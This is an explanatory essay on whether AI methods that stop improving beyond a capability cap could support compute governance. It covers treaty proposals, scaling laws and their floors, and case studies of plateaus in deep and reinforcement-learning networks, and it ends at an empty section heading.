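# AI methods designed not to scale, and what proof of a capability ceiling would require

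## What is a dead-end AI paradigm, and why would anyone want one?

A dead-end AI paradigm is a way of building AI systems that works up to some level of ability and then stops improving, however much computing power its developers use. Engineers usually consider such a method a failure and move on. Some people who worry about very capable AI have wondered whether one would be worth deliberately seeking. If a method did useful work but could never reach human ability, a government could allow it, forbid competing methods at large scale, and otherwise leave developers alone. Nobody has yet demonstrated such a method.

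### Networks, training and compute

Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which are made up of many units that each do simple arithmetic. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function (a common one turns negative sums into zero). The result goes on to further units. The weights hold what the network has learned, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. The network's architecture specifies how many units there are, how they form layers and which outputs feed which inputs. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, mostly use the transformer, an architecture from 2017 in which the processing of each word can draw on the words before it.

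Training sets the network's weights. A program gives the network a stretch of text with the next word hidden, compares its prediction with the real word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. Over trillions of words, this lowers the loss, which is the average error at the task. The network gains its skills through this process, without anyone programming them. After training, running the model is called inference. The weights stay fixed, and the network turns a question into an answer a fragment of a word at a time.

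A method is an architecture together with the procedure that trains it. A recipe is one specific set of choices within a method, such as size, depth and data. A paradigm is a family of methods. The dominant paradigm is deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

Training and running an AI system both take compute, the amount of arithmetic involved, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Close the Gates* (Aguirre 2024) estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took roughly 10^25 FLOP, and that running such a system as fast as a person handles text takes 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per second. At the higher rate, the training compute would keep a single copy running for about thirty years. More training compute has reliably brought lower loss and, with it, wider ability, though Aguirre notes that it is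 hard to predict which new abilities will appear.

### Why limits on compute wear out

That link between compute and ability gives governments a practical way to influence AI development. Advanced chips are expensive and can be counted, while intelligence is hard to define and hard to measure before a system exists. Policy researchers call this approach compute governance. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists several uses for it, from showing regulators who is building what to enforcing rules against reckless developers, and warns that some of the tools were already being piloted while others needed fundamental research.

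The bluntest version is a cap on compute. Aguirre wants an indefinite hard limit on the total compute used to train any one network, and another on how fast the network may run. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for halting the development of AI smarter than people, propose a draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, which they estimate took about four times that amount.

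However, a fixed compute limit allows more capable AI every year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three annually. At that rate, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. A run just under 10^22 FLOP, too small for the treaty to monitor, could then match what 10^24 FLOP could do when the treaty began. A single invention can bring faster progress, as the transformer did when it cut the requirement about sevenfold. If the trend continues, ordinary consumer computers will eventually be powerful enough to be dangerous, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

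Their remedy is to restrict both chips and research on AI algorithms. They call restricting research unfortunate and normally a bad idea, but think it is necessary because better algorithms would keep making AI more capable even if compute were capped. They accept that even with both restrictions, the agreement would not be robust if another paradigm succeeded and needed far less compute than deep learning.

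### A limit inside the method

The same worry led a pseudonymous writer, rotatingpaguro (2025), in *Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance*, to look for a limit that would hold even as chips got cheaper. The essay was the final project for an AI safety course, written at the end of 2024 and posted around January 2025 on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. When LessWrong's *Compute Governance* page listed it that March, it had a score of minus four and no comments. The author expected to find the specific idea "bonkers" in hindsight, but thought somebody should be working on what comes after compute governance, which the author's gut feeling gave another ten to twenty years.

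The essay calls for a "tuned dead end", a paradigm that cannot be scaled up arbitrarily, for fundamental reasons that no series of adjustments can overcome. It must top out short of human intelligence but still be economically useful. The law would then require general-purpose AI systems above some compute threshold to use it. But deep learning would stay legal below the threshold, and each year it would do more with the compute allowed. The regulator would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold or rely on the capped paradigm to undercut deep learning on price.

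The name comes from the philosopher John Searle, who in 1980 imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a closed room and answering Chinese messages by following written rules. He concluded, according to the Language Log post *Searle's "Chinese room" and the enigma of understanding*, that a computer running a program cannot have a mind or understanding, however human its behaviour. The LessWrong author sets that question aside and instead gives the person a library containing every possible Chinese conversation. The person looks up the one that matches the messages so far and copies out the next line.

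The library's replies look perfect from outside, but it is impossible to build. With 3,000 common characters, there are about 10^348 different strings a hundred characters long. Making a library of all these strings a million times larger would extend the conversations it covers by less than two characters. Leaving out the nonsense reduces the totals, but they still grow exponentially with length. The author would like to build a similar limit into an AI system, at a level the designer chooses.

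Limits imposed from outside look harder to police than limits built into the method itself. A government that allowed people to run only one general AI system, a current chatbot, would have to ban powerful general-purpose chips and make chip companies hard-wire that chatbot into silicon. This would end harmless research along with the dangerous kind. The government could instead fit every graphics processor (GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work) with a device that shuts the chip down when the AI on it becomes too capable. But to protect privacy, the device could see only coarse readings, and programmers could try to fool it as often as they liked. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, has worried about a simpler problem, that someone could take a training program that passed inspection because it stays under a safe level and remove the limits on how many times its steps repeat. A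 method that is itself limited has no such added limits to remove.

The essay's main argument for the idea compares AI development to a search across a landscape of all possible designs, where a design's height is its general ability. Developers climb by altering a design slightly and keeping the change if ability rises. A dead end is a local maximum, a hilltop from which every small step leads down even though higher ground exists elsewhere. Developers there can experiment freely because incremental work won't carry them off the hill, and the width of the hilltop sets the size of what the author calls a "playpen". To get higher, they would have to start from scratch. This freedom to experiment is the idea's appeal over Scher and colleagues' treaty, which has to restrict the research itself.

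The picture is a good one, but it holds only if the hilltop is a true local maximum, where no small change to the design's many adjustable parts, alone or in combination, increases capability. Developers can also make large changes. A laboratory that already knows of a more capable approach, as every laboratory now knows of deep learning, can switch to it. A true local maximum would therefore prevent honest developers from crossing the limit by accident, but the law would still have to stop anyone who tried to cross it deliberately.

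### Useful, cheap and stunted

A capped method also has to be useful, so the author distinguishes two kinds of scaling. Horizontal scaling uses compute to add facts and specific skills, such as more case law or more repair manuals. Vertical scaling raises the system's general ability to combine them unaided. The paradigm should scale horizontally without limit and vertically only up to the cap. Without horizontal scaling, there would always be some niche where a deep learning system could do a job that no permitted system could.

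Whether the two come apart so neatly is doubtful. Voyager, an AI system that plays the video game Minecraft, is a useful case. A language model writes short programs for it, each one a skill such as making a chest or mining coal, and later programs can call on earlier ones. The model underneath never changes, so the growth looks horizontal. Yet a program that calls ten others can do things that none of the ten could do, and with enough stacking that starts to look like harder problems rather than merely more of them. (Voyager's own stack became untidy quite early, with near-duplicate skills for catching exactly five fish or mining exactly five lumps of coal.)

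The essay draws two requirements from this. The first is robustness, meaning that incremental improvements must not carry the paradigm past its cap. As evidence that this is possible, the essay points to the many methods that capable people have worked on without getting as far as deep learning has. This evidence is indirect, and it assumes that those people did their best. A method may also have stalled because nobody happened to try the one adjustment it needed.

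The second requirement is that, below the cap, the paradigm should reach any given level of performance with less compute than deep learning. The author did not want a plan that needed more government intervention than compute governance does, and a more efficient method would reduce how much the government had to do. A company convinced that the government would stop it from scaling anyway would gain by switching at once.

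As an example of how a method could be both limited and efficient, the author suggested statistical models trained by a procedure close to exact Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a degree of belief in each hypothesis of a chosen set and multiplies it by how well that hypothesis predicted the data. It uses all the information that bears on the choice between those hypotheses, but it never considers a pattern outside the set. Models of this general kind often work better than neural networks in ordinary data analysis, but they don't scale to the breadth of patterns that deep learning picks up.

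Some months later the author added a note withdrawing the example, because the first and largest stage of a language model's training, on plain text, is probably already so data-efficient that this approach could not do substantially better. The example was also weak because the requirement concerns compute, while Bayesian methods save data. Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian technique that the essay cites, needs compute that grows with the square of the number of examples even in an efficient implementation, so ten times the data needs a hundred times the compute. The author thought that general regression methods, including language models, scale no better than this, in which case the Bayesian models would have no advantage in compute either. The note leaves the second requirement in place, but no candidate meets it. The essay's other ideas are less developed. They include a chatbot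 made of decision trees, from which the author expected little, and a rule permitting only plain language models without added search.

Conjecture, an AI company, instead bases its plan for bounded systems on engineering. It also distinguishes horizontal scaling (more tasks) from vertical scaling (harder tasks), but it hopes to do both under supervision. Engineers would write as much of a system as possible in ordinary code, keep the neural parts small and well tested, and work towards software that follows the steps of human reasoning closely enough for people to audit it. One component, an "empty" language model, is nearly the reverse of the Chinese room. It would learn patterns first and then facts one at a time, with checks on what each addition changed. Conjecture judged that model too expensive to train.

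The plan aims to stay below human-level general AI by never building anything its builders cannot predict. But this limit depends on the builders' discipline. A team that stopped caring whether it understood its system could make it more capable by using a larger network, and Conjecture's leadership accepts that preventing this is a matter for governance. By the LessWrong author's standard, this makes the limit removable.

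### Recognising a method from outside

Any law that permits one method and forbids others is hard to enforce because a general-purpose chip runs whatever program its owner loads. Counting chips is comparatively easy, but to learn which algorithm they are running, a regulator must either read the owner's programs and data or infer the algorithm from external observations.

rotatingpaguro's answer is that methods leave traces. Deep learning consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers at particular levels of precision, and this shows in how a chip uses its memory and its arithmetic units. A different paradigm would have peculiarities of its own, so broad readings might be enough to tell them apart. With luck, hardware specialised for the permitted paradigm would also be poor at deep learning, and a cheat would need a separate stock of chips. The author concedes that a cheat could run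 neural networks on ordinary processors and put up with the slowdown if the prize were a more intelligent system. The hope is that for some decades the slowdown will be too great to be worth it.

The essay proposes a contest to test this. One team writes a program that tries to identify what a GPU is doing from restricted access. An opposing team controls the GPU and moves last, after reading the detection program. A judge adjusts the access until the detectors can win without being able to read arbitrary data. The test is sensible, and the opposing team should move last because real evaders would too.

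Scher and colleagues start with a coarser question, whether a group of chips is running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could eventually answer this, but their plan still has to develop them, so inspectors would at first need continuing physical access. Any concentration of computing power above that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. They consider remote checks immature and open to evasion as long as the chips' locations are unknown, since an owner could decline to update the firmware. Their treaty includes a requirement similar to the dead-end rule, under which inspectors would confirm that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, for instance from a whitelist. Those inspectors would have access to the building, whereas the LessWrong plan would have to rely on a few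 outside readings, even when the hardware is small, cheap and everywhere.

### A dead end by accident

The industry may already be in a dead end, which would make the search unnecessary. Before leaving Meta, the deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun said that scaling language models would not be enough to reach human-level AI, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, from the news site Transformer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, now followed by another age of research.

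Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, thinks it more likely than not that language models cannot become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. If so, the money and talent going into them provide some protection, because they are not going into an approach that would succeed. If the boom collapses around 2030 to 2032, when the rapid growth of compute is due to run out, AGI could fall out of fashion for years. Limits on compute might then do harm by pushing companies to look for alternatives while they still have funds. Ruthenis does not fully trust this reasoning and, on balance, still supports limiting compute. The boom also draws so many people and so much money into AI that the neglected alternatives may get more of both than they would have without it.

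Other people's replies mostly dispute the idea that a dead end in language models would stay isolated from everything else. Coding agents, which add tools and memory to a language model, are already far more useful to programmers than the model alone, and further additions might supply whatever is missing. Language models that help with research can also help find the paradigm that replaces them. The data centres built for language models would be useful for a new paradigm too, since almost anything that runs on a computer would benefit from abundant, cheap GPUs. This last point also counts against the hardware lock-in that the LessWrong plan aims for.

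One reply is that limits on compute may also slow the search for better architectures. Researchers at MIT found that replacing an LSTM, an older type of network, with a modern transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. If the advantage of a better design shows fully only at scale, then finding the next one takes a lot of compute.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander (2026) accepts that language models need a new paradigm but denies that AGI must therefore be far away. He argues that the wait depends on how large a change they need. His list of landmarks on the way to current models goes from the multi-layer network in 1967 to modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length before answering in 2024. The gaps shrink from 43 years to two, but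 the recent steps are also smaller than the early ones, so the list doesn't show that deep discoveries now arrive every two years. Still, if what language models lack is about the size of one of the recent steps, researchers could find a way past the dead end almost as soon as anybody noticed it.

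## What does it mean for a method to stop improving with compute?

A dead end should be visible in a graph of loss against compute, as a curve that flattens and stays flat. For today's methods the curve is regular enough to describe with a short formula, called a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the error floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The rest, A·C^(−α), is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) says that leading laboratories rely almost exclusively on such one-variable laws to project the performance of their largest training runs.

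Researchers estimate E indirectly, by fitting the formula to the runs they have the resources to do and taking its value at infinite compute. This is risky because *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) found curves that fit the same runs almost equally well but diverge widely at larger scales.

### The Chinchilla law and its corrections

The best-known scaling law has two variables. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted

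L(N, D) = E + A/N^(α_N) + B/D^(α_D)

where N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. They interpret E as the unpredictability of text itself. The second term is the shortfall of a perfectly trained model that has only N parameters, and the third is the cost of training for a limited time on limited data. Their fit gave E = 1.69, α_N = 0.34 and α_D = 0.28. A loss of 1.69 corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 18%, as a geometric average.

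Training takes roughly 6·N·D FLOP, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against data. With the best split, both reducible terms fall with the same exponent in compute, α_N·α_D/(α_N + α_D), so loss again follows the one-variable law, with α of about 0.155. The team used its results to train Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat a model four times its size trained with the same compute.

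Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. The Chinchilla team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early. Chinchilla was about 0.16 above the corrected floor, compared with about 0.23 above the original one, so refitting existing runs cut the apparent room for improvement by nearly a third.

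Videau and colleagues also changed the formula itself, raising the sum of the two reducible terms to a fitted power, because they found that model size and data interact in a way a plain sum cannot represent. On their own runs, this cut the average error in predicting much larger models from about 5% to 0.7%.

### Why a curve flattens

Some of the remaining loss is unavoidable for any method. Even a perfect predictor could not be certain of a novel's next sentence from its opening. A method's own limits can raise the minimum loss further. If a model sees only the last n tokens, no amount of training can bring its loss below H_n, the average uncertainty about the next token given those n tokens. As n grows, H_n falls towards a limit, H_∞. The gap between H_n and H_∞ comes from the method's limited context, and a paradigm would need a gap of this kind, caused by the method itself, to be a dead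 end.

A fitted E combines the two floors, and fitting curves to a single method cannot separate them. If a different method gets below E on the same data, part of the floor came from the first method. That may be true even if nobody has found such a method.

A curve can also look flat far above its floor if its exponent α is small. To halve the reducible loss, a developer must multiply compute by 2^(1/α).

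| Exponent α | Compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times |
| 0.178 (from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues) | about 49 times |
| 0.155 (from the original fit by Hoffmann and colleagues) | about 88 times |
| 0.05 | about 1,050,000 times |

A developer who had already spent GPT-4's 10^25 FLOP on a method in the last row would need about 10^31 for the next halving. No company could pay for that today, but the method would still have no cap. At the threefold yearly drop that Scher and colleagues cite, the price would fall by a factor of a million in less than thirteen years.

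### Defining a cap

A cap needs a more exact statement than "the curve is flat". Take a class of recipes R, a task T and a level of performance c. The method has a cap at c if no recipe in R exceeds c on T at any amount of compute:

for every recipe r in R, and for every compute budget C, the score of r on T with budget C is at most c.

The level c must be fixed first and hold for every recipe. Saying that each recipe has some level it never passes is a weaker claim, because those levels could rise from one recipe to the next without end. For example, each model with limited context has a permanent floor at H_n, but a developer can lower the floor by choosing a larger n, so the class as a whole can still approach H_∞.

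The same is true of the library in the Chinese room. Its limit is real if the conversation length is fixed, but if the builder may lengthen the conversations, the only obstacle is the resources this would take.

A tuning limit is a plateau that disappears when a developer changes the recipe within the same method, while a fundamental barrier holds for every recipe in R. The two can look identical in a graph. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. They fitted S-shaped curves to the model's success rate on mathematics problems, and one recipe levelled off at 0.52. The software that generated answers and the software that trained the model were computing slightly different probabilities. Doing the last layer's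 arithmetic at higher precision raised the fitted ceiling to 0.61. Other choices, such as the order of the problems, mostly changed how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

Whether 0.52 was a tuning limit or a fundamental barrier depends on R. If R contains only recipes with the lower precision and otherwise identical settings, the barrier is real but useless to a regulator, because anyone can remove it with a small edit. If R contains every possible program, it includes deep learning and whatever may replace it, so a cap below human ability is not plausible. For the law that rotatingpaguro proposed, R would have to contain everything a developer could do while an inspector still recognised the result as the permitted method. That set is large, and its boundaries depend on what the inspector can see, so a proof would first have to define them.

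### Several ways to spend compute

"Any amount of compute" can also mean several things, because a developer can use more compute to train a larger model, train on more data, train for more steps on the same data, or run the model longer after training. The Chinchilla formula shows that these can have separate limits. If data stays fixed while the model grows without end, the loss approaches E + B/D^(α_D), which is above E. More data lowers that limit.

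*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of extra compute with data fixed at 200 million tokens. With standard settings, extra compute eventually made results worse. Too many passes over the text raised the loss, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Both results came from overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of the training text that don't carry over to new text. The researchers fixed this by strengthening weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, to about thirty times its usual value for the largest models. Loss then fell steadily as model size increased, and a curve fitted to the results levels off at 3.43.

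That floor applied to making a single model larger. When the team instead trained several 300-million-parameter models separately and averaged their predictions, the fitted floor was 3.34, and three models together were already below 3.43. Retuning the models for use in a group lowered the floor to 3.27. The floors are extrapolations from a handful of runs, but the estimates for single models varied by at most 0.02 between repeats, so the differences are probably real. The team also trained one 300-million-parameter model to imitate a group of eight. It kept 83% of the benefit and by itself beat 3.43, which the earlier recipe was not expected to do at any model size.

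Unlike more training, more compute at run time can raise performance without changing the model's weights. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.01, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, stresses that this requires a verifier, such as a set of tests for a computer program, to pick out the correct attempt. Taking the most common answer instead soon stops helping, since the model cannot distinguish a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. If the model's owner can check its answers and pay for more attempts, performance can keep improving after the single-attempt score levels off.

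### A floor on loss is not a floor on ability

Loss is an average over all tokens, many of which have little to do with whether an answer is right. Majumdar gives the example of code, where many programs can meet the same specification with different variable names, formatting or algorithms. Even an ideal programmer's next token is therefore partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero even though the share of programs that pass their tests can reach 100%.

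A large gain in ability can also change the loss too little to notice. Suppose one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a model's probability of getting it right rises from 1% to 50%. The average loss falls by only about 0.004. The standard error on Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of the floor is 0.03, more than seven times as large.

The floor that the data sets on loss is also far beyond human ability. A system that reached it would predict a mathematician's next line as well as the preceding lines allow, and people are not close to doing that for text in general. The definition of a cap therefore has to name a task and a score. A result about average loss would need a further argument to connect it to what the system can do.

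### Where exponents and floors come from

Scaling laws began as curves fitted to experiments, with no explanation of the fitted values. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) predicts the data exponent α_D from two properties of the text alone. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, which the paper approximates as n^(−β). The other is how quickly uncertainty about the next token, H_n, approaches its limit, H_∞, as the context length n grows. The difference H_n − H_∞ shrinks as n^(−γ).

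A training set of P tokens can reveal only correlations that stand out from sampling noise, and the noise is proportional to P^(−1/2). Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the furthest distance at which the model can learn to use context, which grows as P^(1/(2β)). Beyond that distance the text might as well be random. The loss that remains is then mostly the uncertainty at that distance, and substituting it into the second relationship gives

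α_D = γ/(2β)

The team measured both quantities in two collections of text. They predicted an exponent of 0.185 for TinyStories, which consists of simple stories written by language models, and 0.141 for a set of Wikipedia articles. At those rates, halving the reducible loss takes about 42 times as much data for the stories and 136 times as much for the articles. They then trained transformers from scratch on growing portions of each collection. The measured exponents matched the predictions within their uncertainties over most of the range tested.

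This is a strong result because the formula has no free parameters to adjust afterwards. However, it covers only the case where data is the bottleneck, and the experiments reached a useful context of a few tens of tokens, while large commercial models have windows of 100,000 or more. It also assumes that a model learns to use the context within its reach faster than that reach expands. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks and for kernel methods, which compare inputs using fixed features, and they expect these methods to have much worse exponents. Anyone looking for a method that stops improving might start with these, though a worse exponent slows progress without capping it. The team also leaves open the possibility that some undiscovered class of architectures has a better exponent than transformers.

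Researchers disagree about whether redesigning a network can change its scaling exponent. A review of open problems, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), notes that fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on architectural details, and that rigorous theory does not yet cover transformers. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes the hypothesis that changing the architecture or data changes the constants in a scaling law but not the exponents. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report the opposite in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. Their models grow during training, for example by passing data through the same layers more times. One with 7.4 billion parameters matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 on a benchmark with about a twentieth of the compute. The universality hypothesis allows for a fixed saving of that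 size, but it conflicts with their finding that the saving increases with scale.

If Chen and colleagues are right, a slow exponent can result from how a method was tuned, and a clever redesign could remove the slow scaling a regulator was relying on. The universality hypothesis implies that all the architectures it covers improve at similar rates, so if it holds, a slow paradigm would have to come from outside that group.

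Majumdar offers a theory of the floor as well as the exponents, in which the floor is the uncertainty about the correct output that remains once the input is known. No model can get below it, because processing an input cannot add information that the input lacks. Some of this uncertainty comes from missing information that could be supplied, such as a company's codebase or a fact in a database, and supplying it lowers the floor. The rest is subjective, as when readers disagree about which poem is better. A formal proof or a fully specified program involves neither kind of uncertainty, so this sort of ceiling would not stop a system from becoming perfectly reliable at mathematics and programming. Where the ceiling does apply, it also limits people working from the same input.

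Majumdar's exponents rest on much stronger assumptions. The correlations in the training tasks must follow a power law, the error from limited data must behave as it does in a standard kernel method, and the model's capacity must grow without limit as parameters are added. In the resulting law, whichever is scarcer, data or model size, determines the reducible loss, rather than the two errors adding up. The paper's evidence is benchmark scores and a rough measure of correlations in five datasets, with no training runs. It also compares its predicted ratio of the two exponents with Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates, but that ratio depends on two quantities the paper does not measure, so many other estimates would also have fitted the prediction.

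With unlimited data and parameters, the loss in this theory falls to the minimum set by the data, so the method adds no limit of its own. This follows from the theory's assumption about capacity, and it leaves open whether a method whose capacity stops growing usefully would stop improving at a higher loss.

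## Have methods that stopped scaling stayed stopped?

*Chinese room AI to survive the inescapable end of compute governance* infers from the number of stalled methods that robust dead ends exist. That inference depends on whether stalled methods stay stalled when people return to them and try harder to scale them. Researchers have done this with very deep networks, reinforcement learning, training without backpropagation and recurrent networks, with mixed results.

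### Very deep networks

In 2015 the best image-recognition networks had 16 to 30 layers, and adding more tended to make them worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) studied this in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* using plain networks, in which each layer feeds only the next. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one, and a 110-layer network had an error rate above 60%. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in a thousand classes, going from 18 layers to 34 raised the error rate from 27.9% to 28.5%.

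Overfitting could not be the cause, because the deeper networks also did worse on the images they had trained on. A deep network can always copy a shallow one. Inserting 36 layers that pass their input on unchanged into a trained 20-layer network gives a 56-layer network with exactly the same error. Good weights for the deep network therefore existed, but the training procedure was failing to find them. The team called this difficulty "a fundamental problem". They checked for vanishing gradients, where the training signal fades before it reaches the early layers, but found healthy signals throughout, and training for three times as long did not help.

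They solved this by adding each block's input to its output. A block of two or three layers that receives x passes on F(x) + x, where F(x) is whatever the layers compute. In a plain network, a block that can't usefully change its input has to learn to reproduce it through several layers of weights, which is surprisingly hard. With the added connection, called a residual or shortcut connection, training only has to push the block's weights towards zero. The connection has no weights and requires one addition per number.

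Adding shortcut connections, with no other change, cut the error of a 34-layer ImageNet network from 28.5% to 25.0%, but barely changed that of an 18-layer network. Networks of up to 152 layers did better still. On CIFAR-10, error fell from 8.75% at 20 layers to 6.97% at 56 and 6.43% at 110. A 1,202-layer network also trained without difficulty, but its error on new images rose to 7.93%. Kaiming He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, because the network had 19.4 million parameters and only 50,000 training images.

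Textbooks from the 1990s already described shortcuts that connect a network's input directly to its output, and the highway network, a competing design from 2015, had shortcuts with adjustable gates. Residual connections reduced the harm from added depth but didn't eliminate it. In *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019), adding 12 layers to simplified 32-layer networks made the training loss about 3.5 times worse without the connections and 1.5 times worse with them. *ANCRe* (2026) finds that standard residual networks still underuse extra depth, and proposes rewiring the connections adaptively. But the 2015 plateau was a tuning limit, and adding residual connections was enough to remove it.

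### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning kept using shallow networks for another decade. Networks that controlled simulated robots usually had two to five layers, and larger ones often did worse. This was plausible because a robot that learns only whether it reached its goal gets very little information from each attempt, perhaps too little to set millions of weights.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, nevertheless trained networks with up to 1,024 layers. They used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains two networks together. The critic learns to predict whether an action and a later situation come from the same attempt, and the actor learns to choose actions that the critic links to the goal. They combined this with existing tools, including residual connections, layer normalisation (which rescales each layer's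 outputs to a standard range), a smooth activation function called Swish, and fast simulators that supplied plenty of data. Going from 4 layers to 64 raised the time a simulated humanoid spent at its target from about 13 steps in every 1,000 to 649. The gains on the ten tasks ranged from 1.8-fold to more than a thousandfold, though the largest started from a score of almost zero.

The ingredients worked only in combination, so a researcher who tried them one at a time might reasonably have given up on all of them. Removing layer normalisation or replacing Swish with the usual activation function lost much of the benefit. Processing more examples per update barely helped a 4-layer network but helped deep ones. A deep network trained on data that a shallow network had collected did about as badly as a shallow one, because the data covered too little of the environment. Performance also improved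 in jumps as layers were added. In one maze the jump came only at 64 layers, so anyone who had stopped at 32 could have concluded that more depth didn't help.

The recipe has not worked for reinforcement learning as a whole. Wang and colleagues found that three standard methods gained nothing beyond four layers and sometimes got worse. When contrastive learning was trained offline, on a fixed set of recordings, performance dropped sharply with depth in two of three environments. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the contrastive algorithm as the main goal-directed one that improves consistently with depth. Shallow networks can also improve without added depth. In *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), a 2-layer contrastive network that learned from actions in groups of three matched a 16-layer network without the grouping on one of the maze tasks.

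The three methods that gained nothing from depth all use temporal-difference learning. They train a network to estimate the value of an action, meaning the reward that will eventually follow it. The training target is the immediate reward plus the network's own estimate for the next step. Any error in that estimate passes into the target, then into the target for the step before, and so on back to the start of the task.

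Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, examined whether enough data could overcome this. They generated up to a billion recorded steps for each of four difficult robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount. In one of them, a robot arm had to solve a puzzle with 20 buttons. The success rates on that puzzle were:

| Recorded steps | Standard method | Same method with 25-step returns | SHARSA |
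|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 million | 19% | 40% | 95% |
| 100 million | 19% | 71% | 96% |
| 1 billion | 16% | 71% | 96% |

The standard method made no progress over a thousandfold increase in data. The team tried nine kinds of changes, including networks 35 times larger, transformers, longer training and larger batches. Some helped on individual tasks, but none fixed the problem generally.

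Shortening the chain of estimates did help. With 25-step returns, the training target adds up the real rewards over 25 steps before it uses the network's estimate, so a 1,000-step task involves a chain of about 40 estimates instead of 1,000. This is a textbook technique, and the network stayed the same size. SHARSA, the team's own method, also splits the decision between one part of the system that picks an intermediate goal and another that works out how to reach it.

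The first row of the table gives reason to be wary of judging methods by small experiments. At one million steps, a normal size for a research dataset, the method that never improves was the best of the three. Park and colleagues tuned each method on the largest dataset, which may exaggerate the reversal. Even so, a researcher with only the smallest dataset would probably have kept the wrong method.

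Park and colleagues call long horizons a "fundamental barrier", but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They accept that one-step learning might succeed with a much larger network and a very low learning rate, and they cite theoretical work suggesting that the problem is solvable. None of their own methods mastered all four tasks. On the hardest, which involved moving eight cubes, SHARSA's success rate fell from 36% with 100 million steps to 21% with a billion.

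Later work has tried to shorten the chain further. *Transitive RL* (2025) estimates the value of a long route by joining estimates for two shorter ones, and tests this on tasks of up to 3,000 steps. With this approach, according to *GTRL* (2026), information about a goal T steps away takes at best about log T rounds of updating to propagate, compared with about T for one-step learning. For 3,000 steps, that means roughly 12 rounds instead of 3,000. But *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can discard information needed to identify the best policy, no matter how much data there is.

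*TQL* (2026) gives a different reason that transformers that estimate value scale poorly: their attention, the mechanism by which they weigh different parts of the input, collapses. It reports that preventing the collapse lets larger networks perform better. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, got predictable scaling from an algorithm published in 2016. In two simulated games, laws fitted to small runs predicted the performance of runs with up to a hundred times more compute. The best network size grew roughly as compute to the power of 0.43, or about 2.7 times for every tenfold increase in compute.

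Their success came partly from replacing average reward, which did not extrapolate well, with a rating based on how often one trained agent outscored another, which did. Zheng and colleagues also found a range of compute in one game over which the best network size shrank as compute grew. They attribute this to interference between skills during learning and doubt that every environment has a scaling law. Reinforcement learning therefore had several separate plateaus, some of which remain.

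### Training without backpropagation

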